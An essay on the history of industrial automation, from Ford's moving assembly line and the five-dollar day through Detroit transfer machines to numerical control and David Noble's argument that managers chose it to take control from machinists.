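| Chassis stands still and men bring the parts | Before the trials of 1913 | 12 h 28 min |
| Six men follow a chassis pulled by rope past piles of parts | 1913 | 5 h 50 min |
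| 140 men at fixed places along the line | October 1913 | Just under 3 h |
| Line twice as long, 177 men | December 1913 | About 2 h 40 min |
| Powered chain, raised line, work divided further | Spring 1914 | 1 h 33 min |

Assembling a chassis took nearly 11 hours less labour at the end of Ford's experiments than at the start. About nine tenths of this saving came before Ford installed the powered chain in January 1914. The saving came mainly from bringing the parts close to the men, keeping the men in one place and dividing the work. The experiments do not show how much each change contributed, because the managers usually changed several things at once.

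A line also has to be balanced. In May 1914 three parallel lines turned out about 1,200 chassis in eight hours, so each line made about 400 in 480 minutes, or one every 1.2 minutes. At 93 minutes of labour per chassis, a line needed 93 ÷ 1.2, or about 78 men. If one operation took 2.4 minutes, the managers had to split it in half or put two men on it to keep the whole line from slowing down. So they needed to know how long every operation took.

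Ford ended up with 45 operations on the chassis line. According to a list in Assembly Magazine, one man painted bolts and nuts on the left side at operation 42, an inspector tagged defects at 43, and a man drove the chassis out of the building at 45.

The line automated very little of the assembly work. The chain carried the chassis, but men still put on the parts. But dividing the work made it easier to mechanise. When one man tightened the same few bolts all day, it was worth giving him a special tool for them. Ford's assemblers went from a plain socket wrench to one with a crank, and then to an electric wrench that hung above the work on a counterweight. The man only had to guide it onto the bolt and squeeze the grips.

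Labour productivity rose more in final assembly than in the rest of the factory. The Lean Enterprise Institute puts the increase between 1913 and 1915 at 900 per cent in final assembly and 300 to 400 per cent in making components. Nye cites an estimate by the economist Daniel Raff that company-wide productivity grew by 22 per cent a year from 1909 to 1914, which multiplies output per unit of input by about 2.7 over five years. The moving lines were running for only the last part of that period.

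Nobody seems to have planned the line from the start. Ford's managers had worked in breweries, canneries, flour mills and bicycle factories, and some had visited the Chicago meat packers, who moved carcasses past a row of butchers on an overhead trolley. Richard Kroll, who worked on the line's development, remembered that Henry Ford disliked the idea at first and that his staff installed the line while he was away.

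The managers were trying to keep up with orders. Nye argues that if the public had wanted only 50,000 cars a year, small workshops might have gone on making them. This supports the common-cause explanation, but it does not rule out the others, because Ford could not have balanced a line on which every car was different, however high demand was.

### How much of this was Taylor's system?

*Automobile and American Life* calls mass production an "offshoot of scientific management". Nye disagrees and thinks Taylor's system was unimportant to the creation of the assembly line. Henry Ford also denied that Taylor had inspired him, as Hughes notes in *The System Must Be First*, though Ford had an obvious interest in taking all the credit.

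Taylor usually asked how a man should do a job with the equipment available. He did improve the tools, but men still shovelled by hand, in the way they were told. Ford's engineers asked whether anyone needed to shovel at all, and brought in cranes and conveyor belts.

Ford's production line also replaced much of Taylor's paperwork. Hughes points out that Ford did not need detailed schedules or written routes to move work across the shop floor. The order of the machines determined the route, and fixtures held each part in position. Bonuses were pointless too, because nobody on the line could work faster than the chain.

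Nye compares Ford with Packard, a Detroit carmaker that had adopted Taylor's system. In 1914 Packard's 4,525 workers made 2,984 cars, or two thirds of a car each, while Ford's 13,000 made 260,000, or twenty each. This is a poor test of the two systems because a Packard was a large luxury car that sold in small numbers. Packard could not have used Ford's methods to make twenty cars per worker, and it could not have sold that many.

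The Ford factory used Taylor's best-known technique, the time and motion study. Clarence Avery, a former schoolteacher who worked out much of the chassis line, first spent eight months learning every operation in the plant and making these studies. In another department, 28 men joined pistons to their connecting rods, and each man finished about 175 in a nine-hour day. Each assembly took three minutes and hardly seemed worth improving, but a foreman with a stopwatch found that the men spent four of their nine hours walking to fetch parts and put finished pieces aside.

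The foreman split the job into three steps and put a slide along the bench, with three men on each side and an inspector at the end. These seven then made 2,600 in eight hours, or about 1.3 minutes of labour per unit. Taylor or Gilbreth could have done this study, but the foreman used the result more as Ford would have. He changed the bench and the division of the work rather than writing the men better instructions.

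Taylor may also have helped Ford through his work on steel, apart from his ideas about management. The historian Allan Nevins attributed much of the growth in Ford's output to better machinery and "superior tool steel", which presumably included Taylor and White's high-speed steel.

Some of the contrast between Taylor and Ford comes from their circumstances. Nelson found that the money firms had already spent on machinery limited what Taylor's followers could change, and that an ideal arrangement would have needed a new plant. Ford's company had a new plant, a single product and more orders than it could fill, none of which a consultant had at an old machine shop that made something different every week.

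Like Taylor, Ford's engineers timed small pieces of work and believed that managers should plan it. But the line did not need Taylor's functional foremen, instruction cards or bonuses. This difference matters more for later automation than the similarities do, because a person still had to carry out Taylor's instructions, while Ford's engineers were already building theirs into the equipment.

### Turnover and the five-dollar day

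Men on the line had very little autonomy, and many of them left. In 1913 labour turnover at Ford reached about 370 per cent, so the company had to hire more than 50,000 people that year to maintain a workforce of around 14,000.

In January 1914 Ford announced that it would pay five dollars for an eight-hour day, about twice what most of its workers had been earning for nine hours. Officially, about half of the money was a share of the profits, and workers had to qualify for it. Company investigators visited them at home to check whether they saved money, kept their houses clean and stayed sober.

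In 1987 the economists Daniel Raff and Lawrence Summers studied the effects of Ford's higher pay. Turnover fell to 54 per cent in 1914 and 16 per cent in 1915, absence from work dropped sharply, and long queues formed for jobs. Raff and Summers concluded that the higher pay had substantially raised productivity and profits. Ford's profits rose by $4 million in 1914 and by another $8.5 million in 1915. But moving assembly lines spread through the factory in the same months, and a recession in 1914 gave workers another reason to stay, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the pay.

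It is also unclear why Ford paid so much. Replacing a man was cheap if his successor could learn the job in a day. Raff argued in a later paper that savings from lower turnover could not justify doubling wages, and that the company was more likely paying to prevent labour unrest. A few angry men could now stop the whole factory, which had not been possible when each team built its own car.

The higher pay did not give workers back control over the pace. The company sped up the line between 1920 and 1923, and it forbade men to sit, laugh or smile at work. The historian Joyce Shaw Peterson, whom Automobile and American Life quotes, thinks the skilled men who saw machines take over their trade felt degraded but were a minority. Far more had come from farms or heavy labouring. For them a job at Ford paid better and felt more modern, and some took pride in running their machines.

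Ford analysed its jobs much as Babbage might have. The company listed 7,882 different jobs and recorded the physical abilities each one required. In New Learning Online's *Ford on his Car Factory*, Henry Ford reports that 949 needed a strong and healthy man, while 2,637 could be done by men with one leg and 10 by blind men. Nye adds that nearly half of the jobs needed no physical exertion. Many of the jobs used only a small part of what a person could do. This opened work to people whom other employers turned away, and Ford hired thousands of them.

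Yet a job that uses only one hand may still be hard to automate. The blind man could still feel whether a nut had caught its thread. Dividing the work had removed most of the planning from these jobs but left much of the sensing and handling.

### Shafts, belts and motors

In a typical factory of 1900, a steam engine on a lower floor turned long shafts that ran under the ceilings. Leather belts connected the shafts to the machines, so the machines had to stand in rows underneath. The shafts wasted a lot of power, and they kept turning even when only a few machines were in use.

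Electric motors could do away with all this, but factories adopted them in stages, which Warren Devine described in *From Shafts to Wires* (1983). At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts. Next, under group drive, smaller motors each turned a short shaft for a group of machines. Machines could stand anywhere on the floor only in the last stage, unit drive, when each had its own motor.

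Reliable electric motors were available in the 1890s, but Nye reports that they supplied only 3.6 per cent of factory power in 1900 and 18.7 per cent a decade later. By 1929 they supplied close to 80 per cent.

Energy savings alone gave manufacturers little reason to hurry to adopt electric drive. If power made up 2 per cent of a manufacturer's costs and motors saved a quarter of it, his total costs would fall by only half a per cent. The larger savings came from rearranging the work. With unit drive, he could put machines in the order of the operations, use a cheap single-storey building, and run a crane through the space where the shafts and belts had been. Some engineers around 1900 already claimed that electric drive raised output by 20 or 30 per cent with the same machines and men.

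The economist Paul David made this delay famous in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). He argued that owners had good reasons to wait. It made little sense to scrap buildings and shafts that still worked, electricity from power stations was expensive at first, and few architects or engineers knew how to design a factory around it. Productivity in American manufacturing began to grow rapidly only in the 1920s. David found that the growth of electric motors could account statistically for about half of the acceleration. However, he was comparing industries, and those that bought the most motors may have been modernising in other ways too.

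Few of Ford's machines had their own motors even in 1918, according to the historian Lindy Biggs, whom Weber quotes. Medium-sized motors drove banks of machines, and overhead shafts still limited where the machines could go. Nye, by contrast, comes close to saying that Highland Park was the first factory to make full use of unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor. He thinks that nobody could build an assembly line until every machine had one.

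If Biggs is right, Ford ran moving lines for years without much unit drive, so the line did not depend on it. Group drive evidently let Ford arrange machines roughly in sequence. Electricity still helped by powering the conveyors, cranes and hand tools and by lighting the building well enough for precise work at night.

Electrification is also a counterexample to the strong version of the claim, which requires reorganisation to come first. Most factories installed electric motors in their old layouts, gained little, and reorganised years later to get the benefit. Ford did both together because it was building a new factory anyway.

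### What electricity did to skill

Steam power was associated with deskilling in the nineteenth century, and the assembly line appears to have continued the trend. Automobile and American Life reports that nearly 75 per cent of jobs counted as skilled in 1910 and only 5 to 10 per cent by 1924. Henry Ford argued in 1926 that mass production needed more skill than before, and pointed to the 5,000 to 10,000 craftsmen who built and maintained his machines. Both claims could be true, because the number of toolmakers in a factory can grow while their share of the workforce falls.

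Studies of manufacturing as a whole suggest that electricity had a different effect from steam. Rowena Gray (2013) used official job descriptions to score occupations by the tasks they involved, and compared states that electrified their factories at different rates. In states that electrified faster, demand fell for dexterous manual work, which had been in the middle of the skill range. Demand grew for clerical, planning and managerial work, and simple manual labour held up better than dexterous work. So electricity lowered the skill level of blue-collar work but raised the average across manufacturing.

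Gray's estimates are correlations, and states with fast-growing modern firms may have both electrified sooner and hired more clerks. Her job descriptions also date from the middle of the century, after electrification had changed many of the jobs.

Other research supports this average result. Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz found in 1998 that industries using more purchased electricity in the early twentieth century tended to employ better-educated workers. One reason may be that conveyors and cranes replaced the labourers who carried things around. Atack and colleagues also cite work by Jeanne Lafortune and others, who found that new capital in American factories at first tended to raise demand for less skilled workers relative to skilled ones, but that from 1890, two decades before Ford's first moving line, it tended to do the opposite.

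## Transfer machines and "automation" in Detroit, 1920 to 1960

On Ford's assembly line, men still put the parts on the car. On 23 May 1921, less than eight years after the first moving chassis line, the A. O. Smith Corporation, a supplier in Milwaukee, started up a plant where machines did the assembling too. The plant made car frames, the steel skeletons under the body. Assembly's *Then & Now* calls it the first fully automated assembly line.

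Presses bent strips of steel to shape, and other machines trimmed them and punched the rivet holes. Chain-driven carriages brought the frame's side bars and crossbars together. Compressed air blew more than 100 rivets into place in about a second, and riveting machines closed them with 20 tons of force. The line then washed, painted and dried the frame. Each frame took 552 operations, and the line finished one every eight seconds.

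With the older methods, 2,000 workers made 3,000 frames a day, or one and a half each. The new plant could make 10,000 a day with about 90 per cent fewer people, or around 50 each. Some thirty years later, Time's *Corporations* put the crew at 75, though this may have been a single shift. The plant did not always run at full capacity. Assembly reports an average of 4 million operations a day, or about 7,200 frames.

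A. O. Smith had reorganised its work long before this. In 1906 Ford ordered 10,000 frames for delivery within four months, when A. O. Smith was making ten a day. Its engineers raised output to a hundred a day by linking the punching and riveting stations with conveyors. When they began to design the automatic plant about nine years later, they already knew an order of operations that worked. They still went through ten designs on paper before settling on one, rather than simply putting a machine at each of the old stations.

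Lloyd Smith, who ran the company, said he wanted to spare men from dull work that machines could do. He also had the sales to pay for the plant. General Motors had planned to make its own frames but instead signed a five-year contract with A. O. Smith. The plant cost $8 million, and making 10,000 frames a day at the old rate would have taken nearly 6,700 workers. At full output, the plant cost about $1,200 for each worker the company did without, roughly a year's pay.

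### How a transfer machine works

An engine block is harder to automate than a frame in one respect, because it needs many accurate cuts in a heavy casting. At Highland Park, Ford had given each cut to a single-purpose machine, with a man to load it. A transfer machine joins a row of such machines together and does the loading itself. A typical cycle goes like this:

1. Pins rise into two holes that an earlier machine has drilled in the block, so that every block sits in exactly the same position.
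2. Clamps hold the block down.
3. The tools at all the stations advance together. One station may drill twenty holes while the next mills a flat face and a third bores the cylinders.
4. When switches confirm that every tool has withdrawn, the clamps open and the pins drop.
5. A long bar pushes all the blocks forward by one station. Engineers call this indexing.
6. At some stations a probe enters the holes that the last station drilled. If a drill has broken and left a hole too shallow, the probe trips a switch and the line stops before the next tool breaks in the same hole.

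All the blocks move at once, so they all wait for the slowest station. Suppose three stations need 20, 25 and 60 seconds, and moving the blocks takes another 5. The line then finishes a block every 65 seconds. If the slow job is drilling a deep hole, engineers can split it among three stations, each drilling a third of the depth. The slowest station now takes 25 seconds, and the line finishes a block every 30 seconds.

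Ford's managers had balanced their assembly line in much the same way, but they had to time people to do it. On a transfer machine, engineers could calculate the times from the speed and feed of each tool. They also had to predict how long a tool would last so that they could replace it before it went blunt, and they still used formulas of the type Taylor had worked out. His research on metal cutting was therefore more useful here than his methods for instructing workers.

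Linking the machines also meant that a fault in one stopped them all. If a line has 30 stations and each is independently ready to run 99 per cent of the time, the whole line is ready only 74 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰). The Cross Company was among the firms that worked on this problem. It had shrunk to three people by 1933, according to the American Precision Museum's *Ralph E. Cross*, and later became a pioneer of transfer machines. It built lines in sections, so that when one section stopped, another could keep going for a while on stored parts. It also developed tools that a worker could set to the right length before bringing them to the machine, which made them quicker to change.

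### What had to be in place first

A transfer machine depended on the part's design staying fixed. Its drills sat in a steel head in the exact pattern of the holes, so moving a hole meant rebuilding the head. Engineers also had to know the order of the cuts before they built the line, since the work at each station depended on the earlier cuts. In Detroit they had decades of experience with this, because carmakers had been machining engine blocks in a set order since before the First World War.

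High volume mattered just as much. A $3 million line adds $1 to the cost of each block if it makes 3 million blocks before it is scrapped, but $100 if it makes only 30,000. American carmakers had the volume after the Second World War, when buyers had gone years without new cars. Their factory sales rose from 2.1 million cars in 1946 to 7.9 million in 1955, by Hounshell's figures, and six models made up 80 per cent of the cars sold in 1955.

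These conditions did not guarantee that the machine would work. In the early 1920s, Morris Motors in Coventry built a linked machine for engine blocks under its production engineer, Frank Woollard. The controls were too unreliable, so the company went back to running the machines separately. The work had been organised well enough to automate before the technology was good enough to do it, as with Babbage's calculating engine.

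So the transfer machine did depend on a standard block and a known sequence of operations, but not on stopwatches or instruction cards.

### A $3,000 limit

Ford's Automation Department started with cheaper equipment than transfer machines. Delmar Harder, who set up the department in 1947, had spent most of his career at General Motors and had briefly run a company that made stamping presses. Hounshell credits him with coining the word "automation".

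Harder told his engineers to automate the transfer of parts if they could do it for less than $3,000 per device and recover the money within a year. *The Rise of The Machines, 1947* quotes Hounshell's conclusion that each device therefore had to eliminate at least one worker. The $3,000 limit was 10 to 15 per cent more than a car worker's annual wages, which were therefore about $2,600 to $2,700. On a single shift, a $3,000 device that replaced one man would have taken slightly more than a year to pay for itself. On two shifts, it would have replaced two men and paid for itself in about seven months.

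A rule like this was easier to meet where Ford had already divided the work, even though the division did not make a mechanical arm any easier to build. If one man spent all day moving panels from one press to the next, Ford could save his whole wage by installing an arm. If four men each spent a quarter of their time on it, the arm would free just as many hours, but Ford would save no wages until a manager rearranged the four jobs and removed one of the men.

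### The Cleveland Engine Plant

At Cleveland, Ford went much further than adding devices to existing machines. Its planners had agreed in 1948 that engineers could choose how to make the new engines "without limitation by present practice" and without regard to the company's existing factories. Ford was also introducing a new type of engine, so it could plan the product, the machinery and the building together.

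In November 1949 the executives first approved two new engine plants, one to make 2,205 engines a day for the Ford division and the other to make 2,349 for Lincoln and Mercury. Each division would control its own plant, copying General Motors. Less than a month later the executives chose a single large plant instead, under the central manufacturing division.

The minutes do not record a reason for the change. Hounshell suggests that Ford may have put its old habit of seeking the lowest unit cost through scale ahead of its plan to give the divisions more independence. If so, the appeal of high-volume production shaped the company's organisation, rather than the company reorganising in order to automate. Hounshell also considers other explanations, including a compromise in which the divisions got better cost information instead of their own factories.

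Ford's Cleveland plant began making engines in December 1951, with its own automated foundry. The machines set the pace of work, and over the following decade Ford built similar engine plants in Ohio, Michigan and Ontario. How much money the Cleveland plant saved is less clear. Ford's accountants compared the plant's actual costs with theoretical ones and concluded that it fell short, but the manufacturing managers disputed their figures. The argument went on for years and probably led to a tour in 1954, at which the managers presented their own figures to Ford's board.

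### Forty-one workers in place of 117

The union leader Walter Reuther drew public attention to these lines' effect on jobs. The engine-block line he described to Congress in October 1955 needed 65 per cent fewer workers than before. Fourth International, a Trotskyist journal, reported larger effects. It cited a machining unit at Nash Motors that had cut labour hours by 80 per cent, and a trade-press report of four Buick lines where the machining needed no production workers.

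The savings on one line don't show how much labour the whole company saved. The same journal quoted a Ford spokesman who put the fall in direct labour at 25 to 30 per cent, presumably over a wider range of work. Ford still needed people to assemble the engines, maintain the machines and run the foundry. Its Brook Park site, home of the Cleveland plant, employed more than 15,000 people during the 1960s, according to Cleveland Historical.

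The hearings lasted nine days, and the witnesses included a Ford vice president and Ralph Cross of the Cross Company. Reuther warned of "mass unemployment" unless the government planned for automation. Earlier that year, unions had held a conference to press for such an investigation. Chester (1956) reviewed the conference from a Marxist point of view in *Labor Leaders on Automation*. At the conference, Reuther argued for a guaranteed annual wage to support displaced workers while they retrained. According to Chester, the National Association of Manufacturers replied at the hearings that the government should not interfere.

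The employers' best-known answer came the day after Reuther testified in Congress, when Benjamin Fairless, the chairman of U.S. Steel, told a Chamber of Commerce meeting in Pennsylvania that the fears were "just plain silly". His main example, according to Time's *Automation*, was that the number of telephone operators had grown by 79 per cent between 1940 and 1950 even as dial phones spread. The number of car workers had doubled in 14 years. He also calculated that a 1955 car built with the tools of 1908 would cost more than $65,000, which few people could have paid.

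Reuther and Fairless could both be right about the facts. Output per worker in car factories roughly doubled in the decade after 1946, but car sales nearly quadrupled, so the industry could take on more people even though individual lines needed fewer. Employment could keep growing only as long as sales grew faster than productivity. By the 1960s, the encyclopaedia article *Automation* listed car manufacturing among the industries where rising productivity had reduced the number of jobs.

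The congressional subcommittee took a position between the two. It noted in its report that no witness, from labour or management, had opposed automation itself. The Joint Committee on the Economic Report also accepted that some people would suffer, particularly middle-aged workers whose skills a machine made obsolete, and it thought they had a right to expect help with retraining or moving. It did not call for broad legislation.

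### When the engine changed

In the early 1950s American carmakers began competing to sell more powerful engines. One way to increase power is to widen the cylinders. Widening them from 3.5 inches to 4 increases an engine's capacity by (4 ÷ 3.5)² − 1, or 31 per cent, if everything else stays the same. But wider cylinders may not fit in the old block, and if a designer moves them further apart, the bolt holes around them have to move too.

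A machinist with a drill press could handle this change with a new jig. On a transfer machine, it might require new drill heads, new locating pins and perhaps extra stations, and the line would make nothing while engineers rebuilt it. Some variation was possible if the designers had planned for it. Ford's Mercury and Lincoln engines, for example, were to use the same block casting with cylinders bored to different sizes. But *Automation, Transfer Machinery, and Mass Production in the U.S. Automobile Industry* recounts that carmakers soon found they could not fit even minor unplanned changes into their lines.

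Late in the 1950s, the carmakers turned to "building-block automation" so that they could change the engine more often. Engineers built the lines from standard bases, drive units and other modules, and when the engine changed they could replace or rearrange some modules and keep the rest. Ford took a leading part in setting the standards. The carmakers had already standardised the engine itself in order to automate its machining.

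A. O. Smith had allowed for some variety from the start. Slots in the floor let workers move the riveting machines to suit different frames, and changing the dies and resetting the tools took 6 to 12 hours. The plant ran almost continuously until 1958. The company then began switching to welded frames, which were stronger and easier to redesign for the frequent model changes.

### Diebold's advice to start again from the product

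John Diebold, a young management consultant who also testified in 1955, argued in *Automation: The Advent of the Automatic Factory* (1952) that manufacturers were wrong to build machines that repeated what workers had done by hand. He thought a firm should ask what the product is for, and then redesign the product, the process and the machinery together. For the cast-iron block with four holes, this might mean asking whether the cover needs bolts at all.

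Diebold also thought Detroit's methods suited only a small part of industry. Most factories made goods in batches too small to justify a single-purpose line, so they needed machines that could switch between jobs, as programmable machine tools later could.

Electronics is a good example of what he meant. In an ordinary radio of the time, workers soldered loose wires between parts that sat at different heights and angles. A printed circuit replaces the wires with metal strips on a flat board, so every part goes into holes at known positions. That made it much easier for a machine to insert the parts. At the unions' conference in 1955, James Carey of the electrical workers' union described a machine called Autofab that could assemble as many electronic units in little more than a minute as a worker did in a day, which is more than 400 times as fast, assuming an eight-hour day.

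Some machine builders had similar ideas. Cross (1956), in *Automation Tomorrow*, described a 560-foot automated assembly line for a V-8 engine and predicted that automation would extend from the foundry door to the finished engine. He advised planning such a system backwards, from assembly through machining to product design. This makes sense because assembly is usually harder to automate than machining, and a small change to a component can make it much easier to pick up and insert.

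The subcommittee found that new industries often developed the product and the process at the same time, or started with an automatic process and then looked for something to make with it. Polyethylene, the plastic used in squeeze bottles, was made almost entirely by automatic equipment, because making it required precise timing and very high pressures that would have endangered workers. No craftsman had made it by hand, so managers had no craft to divide up or take over. This is a clear exception to the rule that people's work must be reorganised before a machine can do it, although engineers still had to specify the process in detail.

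Diebold advised companies for a living, and a complete redesign would have given him more to advise on than a $3,000 device. Harder's approach let Ford try one device and see whether it paid for itself, without changing the rest of the factory.

### Bright's seventeen levels

James Bright of the Harvard Business School studied thirteen plants that people called automated and published the results in *Automation and Management* (1958). He gave every operation in each plant's production sequence, including moving and inspecting parts, a level from 1 to 17. The level depended mainly on what controlled the operation and how the machine responded. He then plotted the levels in sequence to profile the whole process.

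The table groups his levels and summarises what he thought happened to the skill the operator needed.

| Levels | Who or what is in control | Examples | Operator's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | The worker | Bare hands, a hand tool, a power tool under hand control | Rises |
| 5–8 | The machine, following a fixed pattern | A machine that runs through a set cycle, or starts when a part arrives | Some skills rise, but the total starts to fall |
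| 9–11 | The machine measures the work and reports | A gauge that signals an error | Mostly falls |
| 12–17 | The machine measures the work and acts on the result | A machine that rejects bad parts or corrects itself | Falls sharply |

The machinist of 1880 was at level 4, close to the peak of this curve. Most stations on a transfer machine would fall between levels 5 and 8, and the probes that checked for broken drills would be slightly higher. Detroit's lines were therefore far below the top of Bright's scale, where machines correct their own work.

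The profiles were also uneven. A plant might have a highly automatic machine next to a manual job and still save a great deal of labour. The encyclopaedia article *Automation* cites a 1957 study of a seamless-pipe mill that linked a mixture of devices. Its crew fell from 20 men to 9 while output rose fourfold, so each man produced almost nine times as much.

Bright concluded that automation had raised skill requirements much less than people commonly assumed, and had often lowered them. This surprised people who expected automation to turn operators into technicians. The first steps up the scale require more skill, because a worker who takes over a power tool has to learn to control it. Once the machine controls itself, he may only have to load it or watch it.

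There is little evidence for the upper end of the curve. Few fully self-correcting processes were in use even in the mid-1960s, so Bright had little to observe at levels 15 to 17. He also based the skill trends on his own judgement of the jobs, in plants he had chosen because they were advanced. The curve also covers only machine operators. Some electricians and repairmen had to learn more to keep the new lines running, but Bright found that in some plants the maintenance staff as a whole needed no more skill than before.

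## Numerical control and the machinist, 1946 to the 1980s

A transfer machine makes one part in large numbers, so it was no use to a shop that made twenty brackets one week and fifteen valve bodies the next. Such shops used general-purpose lathes and milling machines and relied on a machinist to adapt them to each job. Jigs helped, but they cost money to make and store, and a new part usually needed a new jig.

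Tracer machines, developed in the 1930s and 1940s, were a partial solution. A stylus followed the outline of a template, and the cutter copied its path. But each surface needed its own template, so one part could require several, as the historian David Noble explains in *Social choice in machine design* (1979).

To automate small-batch production, engineers needed machines that could run by themselves and make different parts. They stored the instructions on replaceable media, such as punched cards or magnetic tape, which a worker could swap to change the job. *Automation and the Workplace* (1983), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, calls this programmable automation. Wartime work on aiming guns had already produced motors and controls that could follow such instructions accurately, but getting the instructions onto the tape was a harder problem.

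### Recording a machinist

Lowell Holmes and Lawrence Peaslee, two young engineers at General Electric in Schenectady, New York, began working on the problem in 1946. Noble (2011) describes their system, which they called record-playback, in *Forces of Production*, first published in 1984.

The machinist works from the drawing as usual. He decides the order of the cuts, clamps the metal, chooses the tools and sets the speed and feed. As he moves the machine, a small generator on each axis produces an electrical signal that changes with position, and a magnetic tape records these signals. To make the next part, someone clamps a new piece of metal in the same place and starts the tape. The control compares the recorded signals with the machine's actual position and runs the motors until the two match. In GE's demonstrations, the machine repeated the recorded movements to within a thousandth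 of an inch.

The tape also recorded the machinist's pauses and mistakes. The engineers could record over an error, and they planned to remove the time he spent measuring the part or reading the drawing. They also wanted to record a slow, careful cut and play it back faster, but had not managed this by the time they showed the system to customers. They had trouble keeping the tape and the machine synchronised when they stopped and restarted a recording. Some visitors thought that a control with about 200 electronic tubes was too complicated for a shop floor.

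A record-playback machine could repeat a machinist's work without anyone first dividing the job, timing it or writing it down, although the metal, the tool and the starting position had to be the same each time. Record-playback is therefore nearly a counterexample to the claim that managers must take over a craft before engineers can automate it. It falls short because GE hardly marketed the system, and GE's engineers did the demonstration machining. A few British factories did use the method. A 1968 study by Erik Christiansen, which Noble cites, found six record-playback machines for boring holes. The machinists who ran them had kept their pay scale and their control over the whole job.

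### Calculating the cut

Numerical control started with making helicopter blades at John Parsons's company in Traverse City, Michigan. Workers there checked the shape of each blade against about twenty steel templates. To make a template, a layout man marked 17 calculated points along a two-foot curve and joined them by hand. Someone then cut and filed the steel to the line, sometimes with errors of two hundredths of an inch.

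Parsons had rented IBM calculating machines, and he asked his engineer Frank Stulen to calculate 200 points instead of 17. A machine operator read each pair of coordinates from a list, moved the table to that position and drilled a hole. After 200 holes, the edge needed only light filing. The tolerance fell from nine thousandths of an inch to one.

For a while, a man controlled the machine by following a list of numbers. Jerry Wyatt, who made the first template this way, used a ruler to keep his place. He was delighted to be rid of most of the layout and filing. Stulen later recalled that the drilling now took "no long-term experience, or feel", and that the company could hire a cheaper operator for it.

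Punched cards already ran the calculator that produced the list, and Parsons reasoned that they could also position the drill. In this case reorganisation came before automation and led to it, much as Drury had suggested in 1915.

In the system that grew out of this idea, a part goes from drawing to metal like this:

1. A programmer studies the drawing and chooses the tools, the order of the cuts, and the speeds and feeds, as Taylor's planning room had done with its slide rules.
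2. He describes the part as geometry, with coordinates for its lines, circles and surfaces.
3. He, or a computer, calculates the path of the cutter's centre, which has to stay one cutter radius away from the finished surface.
4. The path is broken into short moves, which become rows of holes in a tape.
5. An operator clamps the metal in place and loads the tape, and the control turns each number into signals for the motors.
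6. The programmer and the operator try out the first part and correct the tape.

A simple shape can need a surprising number of moves. Suppose the part has a round raised disc with a radius of 2 inches, and the cutter has a radius of a quarter of an inch. The cutter's centre must then travel round a circle with a radius of 2.25 inches. If the control can only move in straight lines, and the path may stray from the circle by at most a thousandth of an inch, the number of moves is

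π ÷ arccos(1 − 0.001 ÷ 2.25) = 105.4, or 106 in practice

A machinist could clamp the same part on a rotating table and turn one handle, so the programmer did more than write down what the machinist would have done.

### The Air Force as customer

Parsons could not afford to develop the machine himself, but the US Air Force could. Its new jets needed wing panels cut as a single piece of metal with their stiffening ribs. According to an article published by the mechanical engineers' society (ASME, 1958), aircraft makers wanted machine tools that could cut whole sections, to eliminate riveted and welded parts.

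In June 1949 the Air Force gave Parsons a $200,000 contract for an automatic milling machine. He subcontracted work to the Servomechanisms Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which had designed gun controls during the war. MIT had more ambitious plans than he did, and in 1952 its engineers demonstrated a numerically controlled milling machine.

Hardly anyone wanted to buy a numerically controlled machine. Up to 1953, only one machine-tool builder, Giddings and Lewis, had put its own money into the technology. In 1955, promoters of numerical control got the Air Force to order numerically controlled machines for its stockpile instead of tracer machines, when the only complete numerically controlled machine was in the MIT laboratory. The Air Force paid to buy, install and maintain more than 100 of them in its contractors' factories, and paid the contractors to learn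 how to use them. Noble estimates that the military spent at least $62 million on numerical control between 1949 and 1959, about 310 times the value of Parsons's contract.

The Air Force's needs also shaped how the machines were programmed. In 1956 Douglas Ross of MIT began developing APT (Automatically Programmed Tools), a general language for steering a cutter along up to five axes. The Air Force wanted all its contractors to use APT so that they could exchange work. APT required a large computer and skilled programmers, and many aircraft plants preferred the simpler languages they had written themselves. Their managers made them switch because Air Force contracts covered the cost.

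Ordinary shops had no such help. Smaller firms made up 83 per cent of the metalworking industry in 1971, and Noble thinks the APT standard delayed by a decade the simpler languages that would have suited them. The companies that used APT also guarded it, and some forbade their programmers to take the manuals home. As late as 1988, big American firms were criticised in a survey of more than 1,300 metalworking plants for not sharing technology with smaller firms, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Greater Use of Automation in Industry Urged*.

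In the late 1970s, fewer than 2 per cent of the about 2.6 million machine tools in use in the United States were numerically controlled, or fewer than 52,000. *Capitalizing on New Manufacturing Technologies* (Adler, 1991) gives much higher shares from a 1987 source: 40 per cent in the United States, 49 per cent in Germany and 67 per cent in Japan. These figures probably refer to new machines rather than all those in use. Either way, the United States had paid for the invention but adopted it more slowly than Germany and Japan.

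### Did managers choose it for control?

Numerical control succeeded because of Air Force money, but Noble does not think this fully explains why record-playback failed. Record-playback needed no computer or programmer and seemed well suited to small shops. Noble argues that managers and engineers disliked it because it left the machinist in charge of decisions that numerical control moved to an office. His argument resembles Harry Braverman's more general theory that employers use machinery to separate planning from doing.

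Much of his evidence comes from General Electric. In January 1946 about 15,000 union members in Schenectady went on strike, and the company gave in after roughly two months. Machinists were prominent in the union's leadership. Holmes began his project later that year, and nobody told the union. When GE demonstrated the system, an engineer from a machine-tool company reportedly said, "Give us something that will do what we say, not what we do."

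GE's engineers spoke openly about control when Noble interviewed them decades later. Earl Troup said that record-playback let the machinist control speeds, feeds and output, while numerical control gave that control to management. He added, "and why shouldn't we have control over it?" His colleague John Dutcher recalled that managers at Bethlehem Steel, where Taylor had timed the pig-iron handlers, asked for an automatic machine to grind steel rolls because the operators would finish only a certain number a day, whatever happened.

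A rival system called Specialmatic provides evidence from closer to the time of the decision. Its inventor, F. P. Caruthers, showed it in Chicago in 1960. It used steel keys that each stood for one operation. The operator put the keys into a drum in whatever order he wanted and set the speeds and feeds with dials. L. A. Leifer, an engineer at the machine-tool builder Gisholt, listed the operator's control over these choices among Specialmatic's "unfavorable features". Caruthers urged an official of the car workers' union to demand Specialmatic, but the union did nothing.

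The best reply to Noble is that record-playback could not do what the Air Force needed. Nobody can steer a cutter along five axes by hand accurately enough to make a jet's wing panel, so there would have been no usable motions to record. Noble concedes this but answers that a machinist could easily do most metalworking jobs by hand. That is true, but the firms with those jobs were not paying for the research.

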